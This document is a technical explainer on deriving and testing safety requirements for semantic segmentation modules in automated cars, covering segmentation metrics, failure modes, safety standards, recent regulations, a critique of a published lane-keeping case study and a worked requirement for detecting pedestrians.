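# Safety Requirements for Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving

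## What the module does and how its errors reach the road

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image one class from a fixed list, such as road, pavement, car, person or sky. In an automated vehicle, a neural network can do this for each camera image, many times a second, and the vehicle may steer and brake based on the result. Other software corrects and resizes the image before it reaches the network and cleans up the labels afterwards. The segmentation module is the network and this surrounding software, as installed in the vehicle. A safety requirement for the module is a testable statement of how well it must perform, and under which conditions, so that its errors do not expose people to unreasonable risk.

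*Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that semantic segmentation gives all objects of one type the same label, while instance segmentation gives each object its own. Semantic segmentation therefore labels two people standing shoulder to shoulder as a single "person" region.

Suppose a car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a person steps into its path 40 metres ahead. If the car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide fills a rectangle of about 43 by 13 pixels, or roughly one in every 4,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image.

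### From image to class map

Most segmentation networks first compress the image and then expand it again. *AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly heavy example. One part of the network turns a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid, in which each cell summarises a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A second part produces grids at four scales, with cells covering 4 by 4 pixels in the finest and 32 by 32 in the coarsest. The coarse grids carry most of the information about what things are, and the fine grids carry the information about where they are. A decoder combines the grids and expands them to give every pixel a class. A person 13 pixels wide is narrower than one cell of the 16-pixel grid, so the outline of a distant pedestrian depends heavily on the fine grids.

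For each pixel the network computes one raw score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If z₁ to z_C are the scores for C classes, the softmax value of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

and the class with the highest value becomes the pixel's label. Say that one pixel on the person's coat scores 2.0 for road, 1.6 for person and 0.5 for car. Softmax gives 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. The pixel becomes road, with a confidence of 0.53, and nothing in the formula guarantees that such a label is right 53 percent of the time.

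The 0.35 for person is lost at this point unless the module also outputs its scores. Whether to output them is an interface decision worth making early, because later components cannot recover discarded scores. Because the list of classes is fixed, an object that belongs to none of them still receives one of their labels.

### Counting right and wrong pixels

Testers score the module by comparing its labels with those drawn by human annotators and recording the counts in a confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented image of 1,000 pixels and three classes, with the true class in the rows and the module's label in the columns.

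| True class | Labelled road | Labelled car | Labelled person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 890 | 6 | 4 | 900 |
| Car | 8 | 70 | 2 | 80 |
| Person | 7 | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 905 | 77 | 18 | 1,000 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal. Pixel accuracy is their share of all pixels in the image, which is (890 + 70 + 12) / 1,000, or 97.2 percent.

The other measures are calculated for one class at a time. Recall is the share of the pixels in a class that the module labels correctly. Precision is the share of the pixels the module assigns to a class that actually belong to it. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number that belong to the class, are assigned to it by the module, or both. For the person, IoU is 12 / (20 + 18 − 12). The 12 correct pixels are subtracted because both totals include them.

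| Class | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 890/900 = 98.9% | 890/905 = 98.3% | 890/915 = 97.3% |
| Car | 70/80 = 87.5% | 70/77 = 90.9% | 70/87 = 80.5% |
| Person | 12/20 = 60.0% | 12/18 = 66.7% | 12/26 = 46.2% |

The mean IoU (mIoU) is the unweighted average of the last column, here 74.6 percent. Published figures are similar. Patel and colleagues report 76.27 percent on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from mostly German cities, and 64.74 percent on BDD100K, a more varied American set.

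Road pixels dominate the accuracy figure. If the module had labelled all 20 of the person's pixels as road, pixel accuracy would still have been 96.0 percent. The mIoU is more sensitive to such errors, but it gives a pixel of a person ten metres ahead the same weight as a pixel of a person a hundred metres away.

### What the vehicle does with the labels

A class map is of little use to a vehicle until other software turns it into distances and shapes. The most common product is free space, the area the vehicle can drive into. One simple method finds it by starting at the bottom of each image column and moving up through the road pixels until it reaches a pixel of another class. A similar method finds the road edge from the border between road and pavement. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) names free-space estimation,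 lane detection and drivable-area delineation as the tasks that need this pixel-level detail.

Labels can also confirm obstacles. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may return a cluster of points 40 metres ahead. Software projects the points into the camera image, reads the class of the pixels there, and assigns that class, such as "person", to the cluster. Software also fits a lane's curve to pixels classed as lane marking, and a second network reads signs in the areas classed as traffic sign.

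Planning software works in metres on the ground, so many designs convert the camera view into a top-down map. *Situation Awareness for Intelligent Data Distribution in Connected Vehicles* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf network to segment the front camera's image and a second network, Cam2BEV, to project the result into a bird's-eye view. The top-down map has a special class for areas hidden from the camera. This class matters in town, because a map without it could show the hidden ground behind a parked van as free, even though a pedestrian may step out from there.

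Designers disagree about how much of a network these tasks should share. *AurigaNet* (2026) puts several driver-assistance tasks on one network because separate networks need more computing power and complicate deployment. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to vehicle makers, describes in its safety report redundant and diverse methods for each major function, with embedded modules for obstacles and drivable space and others for lane edges and signs. When tasks share part of a network, one weakness in that part can corrupt both the free-space output and the obstacle list in the same frame.

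### Where segmentation sits in current vehicles

For two decades, the standard design was a chain of separate modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates a decisive change to 2024 and 2025, when manufacturers began to replace the chain with a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands.

Tesla has gone furthest in moving away from explicit perception. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, said in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the network driving the car no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. Engineers can still prompt the same network to output three-dimensional occupancy, objects or road boundaries, which they use for debugging.

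Waymo, the robotaxi operator, keeps more structure in its system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantics and learned numerical summaries. Waymo keeps the explicit objects and road layout partly so that it can check the system's output during driving. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the company has merged many specialised modules into fewer, larger models, and that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory.

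Other suppliers use older and newer methods side by side. NVIDIA says an end-to-end network does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA while a classical safety stack runs in parallel. Mobileye, which supplies camera-based driver assistance, includes among its established features, in its annual report for 2025, deep networks that find free space. It also plans two independent sensing subsystems for driving without the driver's eyes on the road.

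Saito, Hagura and colleagues at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda give the most detailed account in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026). The main perception network on their production computer gives the planner three-dimensional objects, lanes and an occupancy grid. The grid divides the surroundings into cells and records whether something fills each one, whatever its class. In normal operation, a parallel end-to-end path controls the car, while the output of the modular pipeline is used to monitor whether the car follows the route and traffic rules.

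Semantic segmentation is an active research area, but its role in production vehicles is harder to determine. Waymo's "semantics" and Mobileye's free-space networks may both involve labeling every pixel, but this is unclear from the companies' descriptions. Anyone approving a vehicle should ask the supplier which outputs the system produces at run time and which of them affect braking.

Which requirements still apply depends on whether the design keeps a separate segmentation module. A minimum IoU for persons cannot be applied to a network that produces only steering and acceleration, because there is no segmentation output to measure. Whatever the design, the vehicle must respond to a person in its path by a certain distance and within a certain time, stay within limits on where it may drive, and have its path checked independently. Saito and colleagues give a regulatory reason for keeping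 modules: established safety processes assume components with individually verifiable requirements.

Outputs produced only for inspection are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. They help engineers find mistakes, and Elluswamy argued that they give some guarantees about safety, but he also said that only the control actions matter in the car. An end-to-end network might correctly output "person" on request and still compute a steering command that hardly depends on that output, so its driving behaviour needs a separate test.

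### How the labels go wrong

Where a class map does feed the planner, its errors take several forms, and they lead to different accidents.

| Error | In the class map | Possible result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The person's pixels carry the class of the wall behind | The planner expects nothing there to move, and braking starts late |
| Ghost object | A shadow on empty road carries the class person | The vehicle brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind hits it |
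| Object labelled as road | The person's pixels carry the class road | Free space extends through the person, and the planned path may follow |
| Wrong class within a group | An e-scooter rider carries the class pedestrian | The planner assumes walking pace and turns across the rider's path |
| Shifted boundary | The person's feet lie a few pixels too high | The vehicle places the person too far away and brakes late |
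| Flicker between frames | The person's label comes and goes | The tracking software confirms the obstacle late |
| Late output | The map is correct for an earlier moment | The vehicle responds to where the person was |

Labelling a person as road is more dangerous than labelling them as wall, because a wall is still an obstacle. A requirement that limits misses in general should therefore set a separate, tighter limit for people labelled as road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) points out that many datasets contain no e-scooter riders, so a network will generally classify them as pedestrians.

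The distance error caused by a small boundary error grows quickly with distance. If a camera with the same 1,000-pixel focal length is 1.4 metres above a flat road, a point on the road 40 metres ahead appears 35 pixels below the horizon. If the module places the person's feet five pixels too high at that distance, the computed distance becomes about 47 metres. At ten metres, the same five pixels add less than 40 centimetres.

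Flickering labels delay the confirmation of obstacles. Suppose the tracking software receives ten frames a second and confirms an obstacle only after three consecutive detections. If the label drops out in the third frame, the software can't confirm the obstacle until the sixth, and at 50 km/h the car travels another 4.2 metres in those 300 milliseconds.

Every system has some delay, even when all the labels are right. Saito and colleagues measured an average of 296 milliseconds from the camera's shutter to the planner's output, of which perception is one part, within a design budget of 350. The car in town travels 4.1 metres during the average delay and 4.9 metres during the full budget. Their earlier design waited at a fixed cycle for every perception branch, and one late branch could add another 100 milliseconds. A requirement therefore has to limit the delay in the slow cases, not just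 the average. Khadem Hosseini and Mirzakuchaki (2025), in *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on FPGA for Autonomous Vehicles Using LMIINet*, attribute unpredictable delays on graphics processors to driver scheduling, memory traffic and batching, which are all problematic in a control unit with hard deadlines.

### Broken modules, working modules and the conditions of use

Any of these errors can come from a fault in the module, such as a flipped memory cell, a loose cable, or a programming mistake that swaps the image's red and blue channels. The standard ISO 26262 deals with such faults. The same errors can also occur when the system is working as built, because its performance is limited. Engineers call a limit that causes a hazard in this way a functional insufficiency, and ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers it. NVIDIA gives the failure to detect a pedestrian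 in the vehicle's path as an example.

Abrecht and colleagues use ISO 21448 to describe how an insufficiency in the module can lead to dangerous driving. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency, the module produces a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In their example, someone has put an adversarial patch, a pattern that disrupts neural networks, into a scene with a stop sign. The network misses the sign, and the car may not stop. A wrong output does not always lead to dangerous behavior. If the network confuses an unfamiliar sign with another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

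For the person in town, the triggering condition might be a grey coat against a wet grey road at dusk. The network separates low-contrast surfaces poorly, so it labels the coat's pixels as road, and the car does not brake unless another sensor detects something solid there.

The choice of remedy depends on this distinction. Running a second copy of the network on a second processor will expose many hardware faults, but it won't catch the error with the grey coat, because both copies make the same mistake. Abrecht and colleagues note that even identical wrong labels may need different remedies, since very different conditions can trigger them.

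The operational design domain (ODD) determines whether the manufacturer has to account for dusk and wet roads. Standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. An ODD for the example might cover town streets up to 50 km/h, by day and by night under street lighting, in rain but not in snow. The grey coat at dusk then falls inside the ODD, and the manufacturer has to deal with the weakness. If it snows, the vehicle has to detect that it has left its ODD and end automated driving. NVIDIA describes a similar response to sudden heavy rain that impairs the sensors, in which the system hands control to the driver, or stops safely if the danger is significant.

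An ODD describes in words the scenes that the module receives as pixels. Abrecht and colleagues argue that no one can specify the domain down to every texture, colour and angle of light, so the written description stays coarse and the test data have to supply the variety. The description also doesn't reflect every change in the world. For example, "Town streets, daylight, pedestrians and cyclists present" is as accurate now as it was before e-scooters arrived.

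## Deriving the module's requirements from vehicle hazards

A requirement for the segmentation module starts with something the vehicle must not do, such as hit a person in its path. The manufacturer first decides how often this failure may occur. Engineers then work out how well perception as a whole must perform to stay within that rate, how much of that the module must contribute, and what its network must achieve on test images. If each figure is derived from the one before it, a tester who measures a recall of 93 percent can tell whether that is enough.

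### What the standards and laws require

ISO 26262, the standard for faults, begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C, how hard it is for someone to prevent the harm). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or QM (quality management), for which normal development practice is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A sum of ten gives D, nine C, eight B, seven A, and anything lower QM.

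Failing to brake for a person in the path of a car at 50 km/h is rated severity S3 (survival uncertain), exposure E4 (a common situation in town) and controllability C3 (nobody in the car is ready to brake), so the hazard is ASIL D. The level determines how rigorously a team must develop and test, but it doesn't limit how many people a trained network may miss.

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, comes closer to setting such a limit. It requires a numerical acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, but the developer must choose and justify the number. Abbaspour and colleagues list the usual grounds for the choice. For example, the system may have to be at least as good as the one it replaces, or its benefits may have to outweigh any new risks.

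ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 to cover trained models in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model falls under this document, while conventional pre-processing code stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the same AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers the segmentation network, and ISO 26262 covers the code that resizes its images. If the model can't meet its requirement, the team can return to an earlier step in the derivation and narrow the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor, or add redundancy.

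AMLAS is a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. It separates performance requirements, which cover expected conditions, from robustness requirements, which cover variation in those conditions. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with AMLAS, notes that the method gives only high-level guidance on writing either kind.

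The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules exist as identical texts under two treaties. One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, but the secretary of the responsible working party expected it to be in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The other text is a global technical regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States and China. Each member has to start its own process to bring the text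 into national law, as the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The UN benchmark is a "competent and careful" human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* favours no particular method of applying this benchmark, but would have manufacturers explain how they apply it. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

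China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 systems, where a driver must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which operate without one. The industry ministry announced it in August 2026. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests, and that the standard excludes automated parking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, says the systems must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, a benchmark similar to the UN's.

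None of these accounts of the UN and Chinese rules mentions a limit on pixel errors or mIoU. The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the UN draft deliberately avoids a single performance metric. In November 2026, China released six draft guidance documents on vehicle AI for comment. One covers technical requirements and tests for AI driving systems, but none of the six would be mandatory. For now, a manufacturer that wants a figure for its segmentation module has to derive and defend its own.

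### Hazards behind a QM rating

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue against skipping that work when the hazard analysis rates a component QM. Their example is hands-off driving on motorways. Perception software decides whether the car is on a road where the feature may operate. If it places the car on the motorway when the car is on a similar road beside it, the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit something.

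The Qualcomm team rated this event S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to six, or QM, and noted that the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, however, the team must still assess the remaining risk despite the low exposure, because severity and controllability are both above zero. A component can therefore need safety requirements even if it needs no ASIL.

The argument is sound and also applies to segmentation, although the example doesn't show how large the risk is, because the team assumed that it exceeded the acceptance criterion. Suppose a manufacturer rates a segmentation module QM because the lidar triggers emergency braking and the module only confirms what the lidar finds. If the module labels a person as road and the fusion software then discards the lidar's points as noise, the QM module has prevented the emergency braking.

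The Qualcomm team's derived requirements show how easy it is to get a number wrong at this stage. The software must judge correctly at least 99 percent of the time whether the car is inside its ODD, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requirement is that it compute a score at least five times a second. At five scores a second, it computes 180,000 scores in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 wrong ones. The two limits are compatible only if a "false classification" means something longer than one wrong score, but the requirement doesn't define it that way.

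### The York lane-keeping case

Shahbeigi and colleagues give a fuller derivation, which they call the first detailed case study of its kind. It covers lane detection, but the same steps would apply to a segmentation module. In their example, a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide, which leaves 95 centimetres on each side when the car is centred. A network finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

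| Level | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour |
| Perception | Error in sideways position not above 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour |
| Perception | Continue lane markings from earlier detections | At most 0.94 seconds |
| Component | Consecutive frames without a detection | Fewer than 94 |
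| Model | Classification accuracy | At least 0.889 |
| Model | Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Model | Precision | Above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared position error of correct detections | Below "0.66 m" |

The 0.66 metres come from the calculation of the safe drivable area. The 94 frames match the 0.94 seconds for which the tracker may extrapolate, which implies a camera rate of 100 frames per second. Another component requirement uses a minimum length of 30 centimetres so that debris and worn paint do not count as lane markings.

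The authors judge errors by their consequences. The most dangerous are missing a marking, detecting one where none exists, and detecting a false one closer than the real one. A false marking further away than the real one is less dangerous. Similarly, they say that missing a pedestrian in the car's path could be catastrophic, while missing one on the pavement may pose little risk.

Their template for component requirements answers a weakness in the conventional style. A conventional requirement might be that the detector shall output the lane positions when markings are visible. No trained network does this every time, and the sentence gives no tolerance. The York template therefore has eight fields:

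- the context, meaning the part of the ODD in which the requirement applies
- the condition that triggers it
- the metric, such as sideways error
- the relation, such as "not exceed"
- the acceptance criterion, such as 0.66 metres
- the number of inputs over which to judge, such as 143 frames
- the permitted probability of failure
- the confidence, which expresses uncertainty about the requirement itself and which the authors leave to later work

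The paper covers the whole ODD by dividing it into partial domains. It starts with one, such as a motorway in sunshine, and adds others that differ in at least one attribute, such as a motorway in rain. Only attributes that affect the network, such as road surface, need a new domain. Air temperature may not need one, but the team should record any attributes it leaves out.

### Testing the York arithmetic

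The model's thresholds are the weakest part of the case. Between the 94-frame limit and the recall figure, the authors introduce another number: the share of frames without a detection must not exceed 0.798. They give no formula for it, but it fits this calculation:

0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The paper elsewhere uses 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ as the permitted probability of failure. If this reconstruction is right, the network may return nothing in almost 80 percent of frames, because the probability of 94 such frames in a row would still be within that limit.

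Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if each frame is independent of the one before. At 100 frames a second the car moves 31 centimetres between frames, and the low sun or worn paint that hid the marking in one frame is still there in the next. Suppose that, with probability b, the car is on a stretch of road where the network misses every frame. The probability of 94 misses in a row becomes

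b + (1 − b) × 0.798⁹⁴

If b is one in a million, the result is about 10⁻⁶, more than 1,600 times the limit. Better performance on every other stretch of road would hardly change this result.

Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that systematic failures can persist with certainty. They write that developers must eliminate these failures and that any reproducible failure in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions. This rule is right, but it means the calculated thresholds cover only failures that nobody has reproduced.

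The units also do not match, because the vehicle and perception limits are rates per hour, while 0.798⁹⁴ is the probability of missing every frame in one particular run of 94. An hour contains 360,000 frames, and a run of misses can start after any frame with a detection. Even if frames are independent, the expected number of such runs per hour is 360,000 × 0.202 × 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly 9,000 times the hourly limit on perception's position errors.

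For failures that persist for a while but aren't permanent, the authors use a different model, in which the probability of failure grows by 5 percent with each frame. They report that the initial failure rate must stay below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. This figure fits a product of 143 terms in which the first is 0.027 and each later term is 1.05 times the previous one. But the terms are meant to be probabilities, and they exceed one from the 76th frame and reach about 27 at the last. Capping each term at one and solving again gives an initial failure rate of about 0.24, nine times as high. The 0.027 therefore seems to come from an error in the formula, and the corrected model would permit a much less accurate network.

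The authors then adopt an accuracy of 0.889 instead of the 0.973 they derived, which allows about four times as many errors. They say they balanced the derived value against safeguards elsewhere in the design and results from offline validation, but they show no calculation.

The recall and precision thresholds are derived from the stricter error limit of 0.027, but a detector can meet them and still exceed that limit. If markings are present in nearly every frame, as on most motorways, a detector with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 is wrong in about 9 percent of frames. It would meet the 2.7 percent limit only if markings appeared in fewer than about 29 percent of frames. A recall threshold therefore has to come with an assumption about how often the object is present.

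The limit on position error is given as a mean squared error of "0.66 m", which should be in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be 81 centimetres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. A limit on the average also permits large errors in individual frames.

A segmentation team can still use the York case's chain of levels, partial domains and template, but should not copy its thresholds.

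### A person in the path at 50 km/h

The same chain can start from the person who steps into the car's path 40 metres ahead. The numbers below are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to replace them with measurements from its own vehicle.

In *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, Schönemann (2019) breaks a goal such as preventing collisions with people into requirements for sensing, planning and acting. For sensing, he distinguishes uncertainty about whether an object exists, about its state (position, size and speed), and about its class. In the town example, perception has to detect an object, locate it, and recognize it as a person.

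The module must also detect pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derived requirements for this in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, using a car that approaches a crossing at 60 km/h with a camera taking 30 frames a second. From 50 metres away, the detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and miss them in no more than one frame in five. The researchers chose 50 metres as the distance for a comfortable stop on a damp road, with the car slowing by about 20 km/h every second. But at that rate, the car stops in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres are useful because they give the system 1.5 seconds to detect and confirm the pedestrian. A derivation should still list such allowances separately so that others can check them.

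For a car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a, the distance at which the camera must take the last useful image is

d = v²/(2a) + v × (processing delay + brake delay) + margin

The town car travels at 13.9 metres per second. On a wet road it might brake at 6 metres per second squared and need 16.1 metres to stop. The 350 milliseconds that Saito and colleagues allow between the shutter and the planner add 4.9 metres, and the 200 milliseconds the brakes need to build up pressure add 2.8 metres. With a margin of two metres in front of the person, the total is 25.7 metres. If the image is taken any later, braking can reduce the speed of the impact but can't prevent the impact.

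The car has 14.3 metres between the point where the person appears and the last useful image. At ten frames a second, that is enough for ten images. The number depends heavily on the road surface:

| Road surface | Deceleration | Last useful image | Images available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 21.7 m | 13 |
| Wet | 6 m/s² | 25.7 m | 10 |
| Slippery | 4 m/s² | 33.8 m | 4 |

If the person steps out 28 metres ahead on the wet road, the camera takes only one or two useful images, but the tracking software needs three consecutive detections. No requirement on the module can fix this, so the car has to slow down wherever parked vans could hide people. At 30 km/h on the same wet road, the camera takes the last useful image 12.4 metres from the person.

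With ten frames, the pattern of misses matters as much as their number. A module that misses every third frame detects the person in seven of the ten, but never in the three consecutive frames required for the tracking software to confirm the obstacle. Another module could miss the first seven frames and detect the person in the last three, just in time. Gauerhof and colleagues' limit of one miss in five would be enough here, because two misses in ten frames always leave at least three consecutive detections.

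The position limit also has to be achievable with the sensor. For the example camera, a distance error of 50 centimetres at 40 metres corresponds to less than half a pixel. A class map at full-pixel resolution can't meet a limit that tight, so either a lidar has to supply the distance or the limit has to be looser. Placing the person's feet two pixels too high in the last useful image makes the computed distance about one metre too long, which is within the two-metre margin.

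### The budget for missed people

The manufacturer still has to decide how often the car may fail. Published examples offer little help because they differ so widely. The York limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ per kilometre at the car's speed, while Abbaspour and colleagues use an example rate of 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. Although the two rates are for different events, since leaving the ODD need not lead to a crash, they differ by a factor of about 11,000.

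Suppose the manufacturer tolerates 10⁻⁷ failures to respond to a person per hour. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would then have about three such failures a year. Suppose also that each car has ten encounters per hour, where an encounter is one continuous meeting with one person in its path, however many frames it lasts. Dividing the first number by the second gives

10⁻⁷ per hour / 10 encounters per hour = 10⁻⁸ misses per encounter

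This budget covers perception as a whole, and the module's share depends on what the other sensors can detect independently. The budget per encounter depends on where the car drives. In a city centre with 100 encounters per hour, the same hourly rate allows only 10⁻⁹ per encounter.

The budget can be converted into a recall per frame by assuming that the frames are independent and that each has the same small miss probability q. Among ten frames, it takes at least three misses to prevent three detections in a row, and exactly three misses can do this in four arrangements. The chance of never confirming the person is then about 4q³. Setting this equal to 10⁻⁸ gives a q of about 0.14 percent, so under these assumptions a recall of about 99.86 percent per frame would satisfy the whole budget.

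A module can meet the per-frame recall requirement and still exceed the budget for missed people. Suppose it detects everyone in every frame, except for a person in a grey coat at dusk, whom it misses throughout the encounter. If such a person appears in one encounter in 100,000, the module's per-frame recall is 99.999 percent, far better than the calculated requirement, but it misses one person in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the budget. Requirements for the module therefore have to limit missed encounters. A limit on missed frames is useful as an early warning during development.

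The limit must also apply to each ODD condition separately. If dusk on wet roads accounts for one percent of encounters, the module could miss one person in a million in those conditions and still have an average miss rate of 10⁻⁸, as long as it missed almost nobody in all other encounters.

Finally, the component requirement must apply to the module's output labels. At 40 metres, the person covers at most about 560 pixels, so a clean-up filter that deletes regions smaller than 600 pixels would erase the person even if the network had labelled every pixel correctly. The network's own requirement is one level lower and must allow for losses in the module's other steps. If pre-processing halves the image's width and height, for example, the network must recognise a person about 21 pixels tall and six wide.

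### A template for module requirements

The York template has no separate fields for an object's size, its distance or the time the module may take, all of which matter for the person in the path. An extended version could look like this, again with illustrative values:

| Field | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class | The class and who belongs to it | Person, on foot or in a wheelchair |
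| Size | The smallest object and how much of it is visible | 1 metre tall, at least half visible |
| Distance | Where detection starts and when it is too late | From 40 metres down to 26 metres |
| Region | The area in which a miss is dangerous | The planned path and one metre on either side |
| ODD condition | One condition, with its own limit | Dusk, wet road, street lighting |
| Output | What counts as a detection | At least half the visible pixels labelled person, at most a tenth labelled road, feet within two pixels |
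| Duration | How long the output must last | Three consecutive frames |
| Delay | How old the output may be | 100 milliseconds after the shutter |
| Failure limit | The permitted share of missed encounters | The module's share of 10⁻⁸ |
| Confidence level | How strongly tests must support the limit | 95 percent |

The size field ensures that the requirement covers children. A child one metre tall is only 25 pixels high at 40 metres, and a test set made up mostly of adults would provide little evidence of how well the module detects such a child. The confidence level is how sure the testers must be that the true miss rate is below the limit, and it determines how many encounters they need. It is unrelated to the confidence the network assigns to a label.

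False alarms need a separate requirement. A falsely detected person is not part of an encounter with a real one, so it makes sense to limit the number of false alarms per hour of driving, with the same fields for region, duration and ODD condition. Duration matters because a false detection that lasts one frame does no harm if the tracking software waits for three frames before responding.

For the person in the path, the completed requirement would read:

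> At dusk, on wet roads with street lighting, the module shall detect every person who is at least one metre tall, at least half visible, and within one metre of the planned path. It shall do so in three consecutive frames, taken while the person is between 40 and 26 metres away. In each frame, at least half of the person's visible pixels shall be labelled person, no more than a tenth shall be labelled road, and the lowest labelled point shall lie within two pixels of the feet. A class map that arrives more than 100 milliseconds after the shutter counts as a miss. The share of encounters in which the module fails shall not exceed the module's part of the 10⁻⁸ perception budget, and tests shall support this at 95 percent confidence.

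## Choosing accuracy measures that reflect danger

The requirement for the person in the path sets a limit on missed encounters, but suppliers and researchers usually report mIoU. A module can improve its mIoU while missing more people, so testers also need measures that penalize dangerous errors more than harmless ones.

### Why pixel averages hide danger

*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) first calculates how much of a scene each pixel covers. At a distance of 50 metres, the paper's camera captures a height of 10 metres in 1,080 pixels, so each pixel covers 0.93 centimetres. A person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide then covers about 9,900 pixels, or 0.5 percent of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. If a network labels this whole person as road, pixel accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

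That camera has a narrow field of view. The town car's camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shows the same person as 34 by 10 pixels, or 0.016 percent of the image. The loss of accuracy would be too small to show after rounding.

The mIoU gives small classes only slightly more weight. Many driving benchmarks score 19 classes, so a fall of 19 points in one class's IoU lowers the mIoU by one point. If retraining cuts the IoU for persons from 80 to 61 percent, a gain of just over one point in each of the other 18 classes hides the loss.

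Even the IoU for persons can mislead, because testers usually pool the pixels of everyone in the test set. In the town car's camera, a person 10 metres ahead covers 8,500 pixels and a person 40 metres ahead covers about 530. If the test set contains only these two people, a network that labels the near person perfectly and misses the far one entirely has an IoU of 94 percent, even though it has missed half the people.

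In *What Does Really Count?* (2023), Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues relabelled part of a person as road in a network's output for a Cityscapes image. The altered output still had an mIoU of 60.67 percent, close to the average of 61.47 percent for single images in the validation set. An engineer who sorted the images by mIoU to find the bad ones would have missed it.

### Searching for clusters of errors

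Cheng and his co-authors consider where the misclassified pixels are. Five scattered over an image are probably noise, but five next to each other may be an object, and they matter most if they are in the car's path. Their method classifies each test image as safe or unsafe in three steps.

The first step discards errors outside a critical region. In the experiment, this region is at the bottom centre of the image and covers 70 percent of its height and 60 percent of its width, so the method ignores errors in the other 58 percent of the image. A fixed region is crude, since someone about to step off the pavement may stand outside it. For the town car, it would be better to define the region by projecting the planned path and the metre on either side into each image.

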